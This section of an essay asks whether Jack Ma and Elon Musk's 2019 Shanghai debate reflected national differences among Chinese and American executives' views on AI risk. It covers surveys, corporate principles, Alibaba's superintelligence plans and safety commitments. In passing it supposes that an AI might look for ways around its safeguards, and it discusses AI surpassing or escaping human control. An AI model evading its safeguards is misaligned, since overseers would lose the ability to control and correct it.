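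Musk had not explained on stage why smarter machines would be dangerous, so many reporters also drew on older material. The South China Morning Post and Phoenix repeated his earlier comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". Wccftech quoted a past warning that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation, and the Taipei Times cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died the year before and had feared that AI would "annihilate" humanity. TechCentral wrote that Musk "fears doomsday is coming". This was fair background, but it made the conversation sound much more like a debate about machines destroying humanity than it had been. Musk did sound ominous at times in Shanghai. He called Ma's optimism "famous last words", and ITPro understood his boot loader comparison as a warning that civilisation could end and be replaced by a superior type of life. But he did not explain how machines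 would cause this, and he said he hoped they would be nice.

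## Did the two men speak for Chinese and American executives?

In Shanghai, Ma did not dismiss fear of AI as a Western worry, though people often say he did. He never mentions the West or Europe in Boreham and Ding's transcript. He says the people who worry are "college smart", and counts Musk, an American businessman, among the street smart. That division would put worried professors in Beijing and Boston in the same group.

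The geography comes from a talk Ma gave in Paris 15 weeks before the debate, and his main subject there was regulation.

### The worries of Europe

On 16 May 2019, the French advertising executive Maurice Lévy interviewed Ma at VivaTech, a large technology conference. Ma complained that Europeans make rules and laws as soon as they start to worry. Soo's *Alibaba's Jack Ma says he is 'worried' Europe will stifle innovation* quotes him as saying, "I worry about Europe, and I worry about the worries of Europe." Afrikan Heroes' *Jack Ma Feels Sorry For Countries That Use Laws To Muffle Innovation* includes what he said next: "Africa does not worry. Asia does not worry."

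Ma had two recent examples of regulation in the European Union. Its data protection law had been in force for a year and made companies justify their use of personal data. Morris (2019) explained in *Rules and red tape holding back tech revolution, says Ma* that the European Commission had also published ethical guidelines for AI in April 2019, which called for human oversight. Drawing on Alibaba's history, Ma said that when the company was young, Chinese officials did not know how to regulate the internet because nobody knew what it would look like, and this gave Alibaba the chance to grow fast. Chinese entrepreneurs solved problems first and thought about rules later.

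Ma had said much the same in Davos in January, when he called Europe "too anxious" about data and privacy and said that Africa "believes in technology". Qu and Zhao (2019), who reported the remarks for Caixin Global, pointed out that much of Alibaba's business relied on its users' data, so he had a reason to play down such concerns.

VentureBeat expressed astonishment that the Paris audience applauded a Chinese businessman for praising a lack of rules, since China's internet controls had kept out Google, Facebook and Twitter. This is a good objection to Ma's picture of China but a weaker one to his account of Alibaba, whose main early foreign rival, eBay, did operate in China and lost to Alibaba there.

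Ma also made fun of people who fear AI, but reports of what he said differ. In VentureBeat's version, he imitates Europeans who say AI will destroy "a lot of things, human life". In The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2019* (2019), they say it will destroy jobs. The South China Morning Post (2019) quotes only "a lot of things", followed by "forget it". So he may have been dismissing fears about the end of humanity or only about unemployment. In all three versions he answered that Alibaba used AI to catch thieves, which addresses neither fear.

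The Paris talk is therefore the closest match to the "Western worry" that people remember, but Ma was talking about Europe. Soo and Morris both contrast Europe with the United States and China, which had built technology giants. Musk fits Ma's division especially poorly because he is an American who grew up in South Africa, and Ma said Africa did not worry.

### The case for a national reading

Ma and Musk could still have been typical of their countries without saying so. Between 1990 and 2019, China's real output per person rose more than tenfold, while America's rose by about half. A Chinese executive in 2019 had seen new technology arrive along with better food, housing and medicine, and had good reason to expect further improvement. American executives had grown up in a rich country with a long tradition of stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some also knew or funded the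 philosophers and researchers studying how superintelligence might go wrong.

*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, an essay of September 2025, contrasts Silicon Valley, which treats technology as a force with its own direction, with a Chinese industry that treats it as a tool. Chinese founders talk about hardware, consumer apps and cheap models, and seldom about machines surpassing people. The essay finds no Chinese counterpart to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who warned early that AI could destroy humanity, or to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds research on preventing it. On this reading, Ma's toy and Musk's boot loader are each what one would expect from an executive in his country.

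Surveys of the public support part of this. In 2019 Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the World Risk Poll, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China 59% expected it to help and 9% expected harm, whereas in North America 47% expected harm. Ipsos found a similar gap in late 2021, when it asked about 1,000 people in each country whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78% said they did, compared with 35% in the United States. In spring 2024 the figures were 83% and 39%.

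Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, so the Chinese figures are probably too high, though the sample alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. But none of these questions was about superintelligence, and someone who enjoys using current technology could still think that a machine much smarter than people would be dangerous.

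Researchers' forecasts showed the opposite pattern. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the 352 who replied, those with a first degree from China gave a median of 28 years, and those with one from the United States gave 76. The researchers educated in China were therefore much closer to Musk on how soon machines would catch up, while those educated in America were closer to Ma.

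That result calls for some caution, because each country supplied only a fraction of the 352 replies and small changes in wording greatly altered the answers. When the question covered every occupation instead of every task, the overall median rose from 45 years to 122. Still, it is hard to argue that Ma's disbelief in smarter machines was the Chinese view when the researchers educated in China expected such machines within a generation.

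### Chinese executives before the debate

The best support for the view that Ma and Musk spoke for their countries' executives comes from Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu. In January 2018 he rejected Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, saying that people can keep the world safe. *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'* (Yao, 2018) reports that he gave the example of nuclear weapons, which had killed many people but which "we can control".

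Li had heard the same comparison from Musk in 2015, when he interviewed Musk and Bill Gates together. Musk said that releasing nuclear energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult, and concluded that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to humanity's survival, reports that Gates took the danger just as seriously.

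Li's version is more accurate about history than about AI. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this took treaties, inspections, guarded stockpiles and some luck. An AI might also look for ways around its safeguards, which a bomb cannot do. At most, the example shows that people can control a dangerous technology when they are frightened enough to try.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who once ran Google's business in China, was just as calm but had better reasons. In January 2019 he wrote that AI learns from huge amounts of data within a single domain. He compared it to Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who won the French Scrabble championship by memorising 386,000 words without speaking French. *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood. Here's How We Can Protect Workers* (Lee, 2019) argued that asking when AI would surpass people was a little like asking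 when Richards would win France's top literary prize. Lee dismissed talk of "robot overlords" but thought AI could technically displace hundreds of millions of jobs in about 15 years. He also worried about inequality, hacking and privacy.

Lee sounded like Ma when he wrote that AI has no compassion and that nobody would want a chatbot to tell them they have cancer. But he never said that superior machines were impossible. He told Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI* that he could not guarantee scientists would not find the missing breakthroughs, but that he believed AGI was still many decades away. The abilities he listed as missing included understanding ordinary language and learning across many domains, and large language models acquired a good deal of both within a few years. Lee had said what would have to happen before AGI, so this progress could count against his forecast. His views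 are also weak evidence of a national outlook, since he earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh and worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google.

Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent and no relation of Jack Ma, was more troubled. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) reports that he spoke at the first WAIC in September 2018, a year before the debate, and said AI would bring "unprecedented challenges" and that companies and countries could not explore it blindly. He said people in China had already used AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly and could use it for more targeted fraud. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) adds that he put four questions to the industry, including whether people would be able to control AI.

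Tencent turned the four questions into principles, that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The English initials, ARCC, sound like "ark", and Tencent Research Institute compares the principles to Noah's Ark. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019) explains "controllable" as making sure that people are "always" in charge. It also says that worries about extinction should not stop people from pursuing new technologies. This is a middle position. Writing a rule to keep people in charge implies that they might not be, which Jack Ma called impossible.

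At another WAIC, Pony Ma even used a form of Musk's argument from games. Tencent had built a program that could outplay people at its battle game *King of Glory*, and he said this showed AI trained in realistic games might work generally in the real world. His figure for the game's complexity was probably 10 to the power of 20,000, far beyond Go's, but Yicai Global's *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* garbles it.

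### What the Beijing AI Principles say

On 25 May 2019, nine days after Ma said that Asia does not worry, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released 15 AI principles with universities, state research institutes and an industry league. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies in the league.

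Most of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* concern familiar matters such as privacy, fairness and employment. One calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, and says that people should consider "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. Xinhua's article leaves out the sentence on superintelligence, so its readers would have learned only about the nearer risks.

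The principles are mildly worded. They encourage research but do not limit what anyone may build or penalize anyone who ignores them. The lead drafter was Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a league's endorsement does not show that the head of each member company read the last principle or agreed with it. But the document does show that well-placed people in Beijing took superintelligence seriously enough to write about it three months before the debate, and an industry league that included Ma's own company had endorsed research into a danger that he told Musk did not exist.

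In March 2019, Baidu and Tencent also called on the Chinese government to regulate new technologies, according to the South China Morning Post. Li told a full session of China's national political advisory body that the government should lead research on AI ethics, and that discussion of the subject in China had only just begun (China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019)). He was talking about leaks of personal data rather than machines out of control.

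In 2018 Li said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, and many of them objected online. At VivaTech in 2019 Yann LeCun of Facebook said that Chinese people find facial recognition "kind of normal", which may be true of most. But the reaction to Li's remark shows that "Asia does not worry" was wrong even about the subject Ma knew best.

### The American quarrel

American executives had been arguing in public about AI for years. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were pretty irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In May 2018, at the VivaTech conference before the one Ma attended, Eric Schmidt, who had led Google for a decade, said that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. On Musk's side, Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, had written in 2015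 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

In *Architects of Intelligence*, an American book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) noted that none of the very prominent public figures warning about AI was an expert in the field, and said Musk had used "especially extreme rhetoric". So even among Americans who worked with technology, Musk's language was unusually extreme, though some distinguished people shared his fears.

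| Executive | Country | Background | View of AI escaping human control, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Ma | China | English teacher | Impossible |
| Robin Li | China | Computer science | People can control it |
| Kai-Fu Lee | China | Computer science | Far off; jobs matter more |
| Pony Ma | China | Computer science | An open question |
| Elon Musk | United States | Physics, economics | Biggest threat to humanity |
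| Bill Gates | United States | Programmer | As serious as Musk says |
| Mark Zuckerberg | United States | Programmer | Doomsday talk is irresponsible |
| Eric Schmidt | United States | Computer science | Musk is "exactly wrong" |

There is some national difference, since no Chinese executive in the table joined Musk in sounding the alarm. But Li and Schmidt would have agreed with each other more than with Musk. In October 2018 Baidu also became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a group that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had set up to ease concerns about the technology (CNN (2018)). Baidu left in 2020, when relations between China and the United States were much worse.

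### Training, profit and the government's wishes

The table also suggests that Ma's calm and Musk's worry did not come from one being a trader and the other an engineer. Li, Lee, Zuckerberg and Schmidt all knew far more about computers than Ma, and all of them were calm. A background in trade may explain why Ma talked about hearts and mosquitoes where Lee cited the limits of machine learning, but not why Ma reached his conclusion.

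Commercial interest is a better explanation, though it fits some cases better than others. It fits Ma's Paris talk very well, since stricter privacy law would have cost Alibaba money. It also fits Zuckerberg, whose company used AI to choose what billions of people saw. Musk's interests conflicted, because fear of AI could attract money and staff to Neuralink, which he presented as the remedy, but Tesla needed customers and regulators to trust the AI-based driver-assistance software it sold.

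Chinese executives also had to consider what their government wanted to hear. In its 2017 plan, the government made AI a national goal, which WAIC existed to advertise. It also warned in the plan that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy and unsettle international relations, so these subjects were safe, and Li chose them. A Chinese businessman who warned at the government's own fair that AI might end civilisation would have taken a much larger risk than a foreign guest who did so.

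But Ma was not cautious. In Paris he told foreigners that Chinese officials had once had no idea how to regulate the internet, and the next year he gave a speech criticising the financial regulators to their faces. What happened to Ant after that speech taught others to be careful. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a long period in which large Chinese companies stopped offering grand visions and talked about compliance. The founder of the delivery company Meituan drew scrutiny even for posting a Tang dynasty poem online, because readers took it as criticism of the state. The lack of alarming speeches from Chinese executives for several years after 2020 is therefore poor evidence of what they believed.

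### The Tesla tax exemption

Musk had reasons to please the Chinese government too. On Friday 30 August, the day after the debate, China's industry ministry announced that all Tesla models sold in the country would be exempt from a 10% purchase tax. China usually reserved this exemption for electric cars from domestic makers, according to IndustryWeek. The cheapest imported Model 3 cost 363,900 yuan that day. China charges the tax on the price before value-added tax, so the exemption saved the car's buyer roughly 32,000 yuan, or $4,500. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4.8%.

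*Musk's China Charm Offensive Nets Tesla Tax Break Amid Trade War* (2019), a Bloomberg story published by Caixin Global, opens by saying that Musk's charm offensive "appears to have paid off". The debate was on Thursday, Musk reportedly met the transport minister on Friday, and the tax exemption was announced later that day. The announcement gave no reason for the exemption, and the story offers no evidence of a link apart from the timing.

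The exemption does show how much the government could do for Musk. Local banks had also lent Tesla as much as $521 million for the factory. Musk therefore had strong reasons to take part, praise the speed of Chinese builders and call China the world leader in environmental sustainability, and he did all three. It would be unwise to treat those compliments as his independent judgement.

The timing does not prove that the debate earned Tesla the tax break. Ministries seldom decide such things overnight, so officials had probably settled the matter before Musk went on stage. They also had other motives. A week earlier Trump had ordered American companies to look for alternatives to China, and a favour to Tesla showed those companies the benefits of staying. Yale Zhang, a car-industry consultant in Shanghai, told IndustryWeek that the state wanted a strong competitor to push domestic carmakers.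 Musk also did not change his views on AI to suit his hosts, as he contradicted China's most famous businessman at a Chinese conference.

### Alibaba sets out to build superintelligence

The strongest evidence against treating the two men as representatives of Chinese and American executives came from Ma's own company. On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, one of Alibaba's 18 founders and its chief executive since 2023, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning. He said AI would go on to become a superintelligence that surpassed people and could improve itself.

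Wu set out three stages, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives in full. In the first, AI learns by reading what people have written. In the second, which he thought had already begun, people set the goals and AI uses tools to reach them. In the third, AI surpasses people. Wu said that to do this, AI has to learn from raw data instead of human summaries. An AI that designs cars, for example, might learn from everything a vehicle records instead of depending on customer surveys. AI also has to build its own training systems and improve its own design.

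Musk told Ma something similar in 2019, and Ma called it impossible. The third stage, in particular, drops Ma's premise that a creation cannot surpass its creator. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* calls the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Citing the researcher Matt Sheehan, the essay also notes that the government's new AI policy did not mention AGI as a driver of change. Wu was therefore not simply repeating the official line.

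Wu asked how people would live alongside a superintelligence and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He didn't mention any way it could go wrong. He compared superintelligence to electricity and predicted that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them. He thus agreed with Musk that AI would surpass human intelligence, but shared Ma's optimism about it.

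Alibaba backed the speech with a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure, with more to follow, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). In a speech that November, the company was more cautious about timing and said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future" (Zhang, 2025).

In September 2026, Wu said that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as people and might one day do 1,000 times as much as people, an increase of more than 33,000-fold. He also expected them to take over 99.9% of cognitive work eventually, according to Yicai Global. These figures describe the amount of thinking, not its quality. A thousand clerks do more thinking than one physicist but will not necessarily make the same discoveries. Wu addressed quality separately, predicting millions of AI scientists and experts in every field.

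Alibaba also reported progress on self-improvement. Its model Qwen3.8-Max ran on its own for a month and completed 33 rounds of designing experiments, preparing data and diagnosing errors. Its score on an index that combines several tests rose from 40 to 45, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which carries the company's press release. In a second experiment, the model spent more than 60 hours redesigning part of a chip and made it 42% smaller. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, a Chinese report from the conference, says people took no part in the 33 rounds and that Wu presents such self-improvement as the path to superintelligence. Both accounts credit the higher score partly to other training methods, so the model's own contribution is unclear.

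Ma has not gone so far. Ding reported that Ma told Alibaba staff in 2025 that AI should serve people, and Wu would agree. Wu closed his 2026 speech by saying that machines should take on the heavy work and leave people more time to appreciate the beauty of life, much as Ma had promised in Shanghai.

### Other Chinese companies

Robin Li still disagrees with Musk, and he now disagrees with Wu as well. In an interview that Time published in January 2026, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), he said that the American mainstream treats AGI like the Manhattan Project, whereas China has factories to run and cares about applications. He was "not even convinced" that one model could be better than anyone at everything. He added that even an Einstein can hardly solve a problem without knowing that it exists. He wanted regulators to stay half a step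 behind the technology.

Li presented this as the Chinese view, but it also suits Baidu's business of selling search, robotaxis and digital salespeople. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and might be two, five or ten years away. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was more guarded in 2025, when he expected AI to surpass people in some respects by 2030 but remain behind them in many others.

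Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, made the gloomiest remarks. In November 2025 he told a conference in Wuzhen that he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He thought AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and said technology companies should defend the public. He was worried about livelihoods, as Ma had been in 2017, rather than about machines seizing control.

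Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and be more open about the models' limits.

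In 2025, METR listed 12 companies that had published the kind of policy promised in Seoul. The list included xAI but no Chinese companies. Because signing was easy, the commitments are better evidence of what companies thought they should say than of what they would do. By 2024, many Chinese companies were willing to say publicly that advanced AI needed special precautions, which few of them had done when Ma met Musk.

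### The split among American leaders

In 2023 people in both countries' AI industries disagreed about the technology's dangers, although the idea that Ma and Musk spoke for their countries' executives briefly looked stronger than it had in 2019. On 18 May Li told a conference in Tianjin that the greatest danger to humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention (China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023)). Twelve days later Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, also signed it, as did Yi Zeng, who had drafted the Beijing principles. LeCun, who still worked for Zuckerberg, did not sign and continued to ridicule the idea.

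The Americans have not agreed since. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told VivaTech in June 2025 that AI was "the greatest equalizer of people" ever created, according to AP's *Nvidia chief calls AI ‘the greatest equalizer’* (2025). At the same event he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, after Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he wanted everyone to have their own. He conceded that it would raise new safety concerns, which Wu did not do two months later.

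The leaders who warn about AI are also building it. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed one stage of training in 2026, but neither stopped, and Musk runs a company that competes with them. Huang sells chips to most of these companies. A general slowdown would hurt him more than almost anyone, so his optimism deserves the same suspicion as Ma's remarks about privacy.

### What one pair of speakers can show

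Suppose half of the executives in each country are calm about AI and half are worried. Picking one at random from each country then gives a 25% chance of a calm Chinese executive and a worried American one, as in the Shanghai debate. If instead 90% of the Chinese executives are calm and 90% of the Americans are worried, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. That pairing is therefore about 3.2 times as likely if the countries differ this much as it is if they don't differ at all. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give a probability of about 76% to the countries differing this much.

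Ma and Musk were not chosen at random. Musk was the most famous pessimist about AI in American business, and a conference that wanted a lively opening could find an optimist in any country to debate him. If the organisers in Shanghai had invited Zuckerberg and Pony Ma instead, the audience might have concluded that Americans are relaxed about AI and the Chinese are careful.

The public surveys are much better evidence of a national difference, and they do show one, at least about the products people already use. Executives in the two countries differed modestly in 2019, mainly in that the Chinese executives did not talk about extinction. The difference has since become harder to describe, because how capable machines will become and how dangerous they will be are separate questions. Ma more or less thought machines would be neither very capable nor very dangerous, and Musk thought they would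 be both. Wu and Zuckerberg expect superintelligence and mostly welcome it. Neither Ma nor Musk defended that view in Shanghai, but executives in both countries now hold it.
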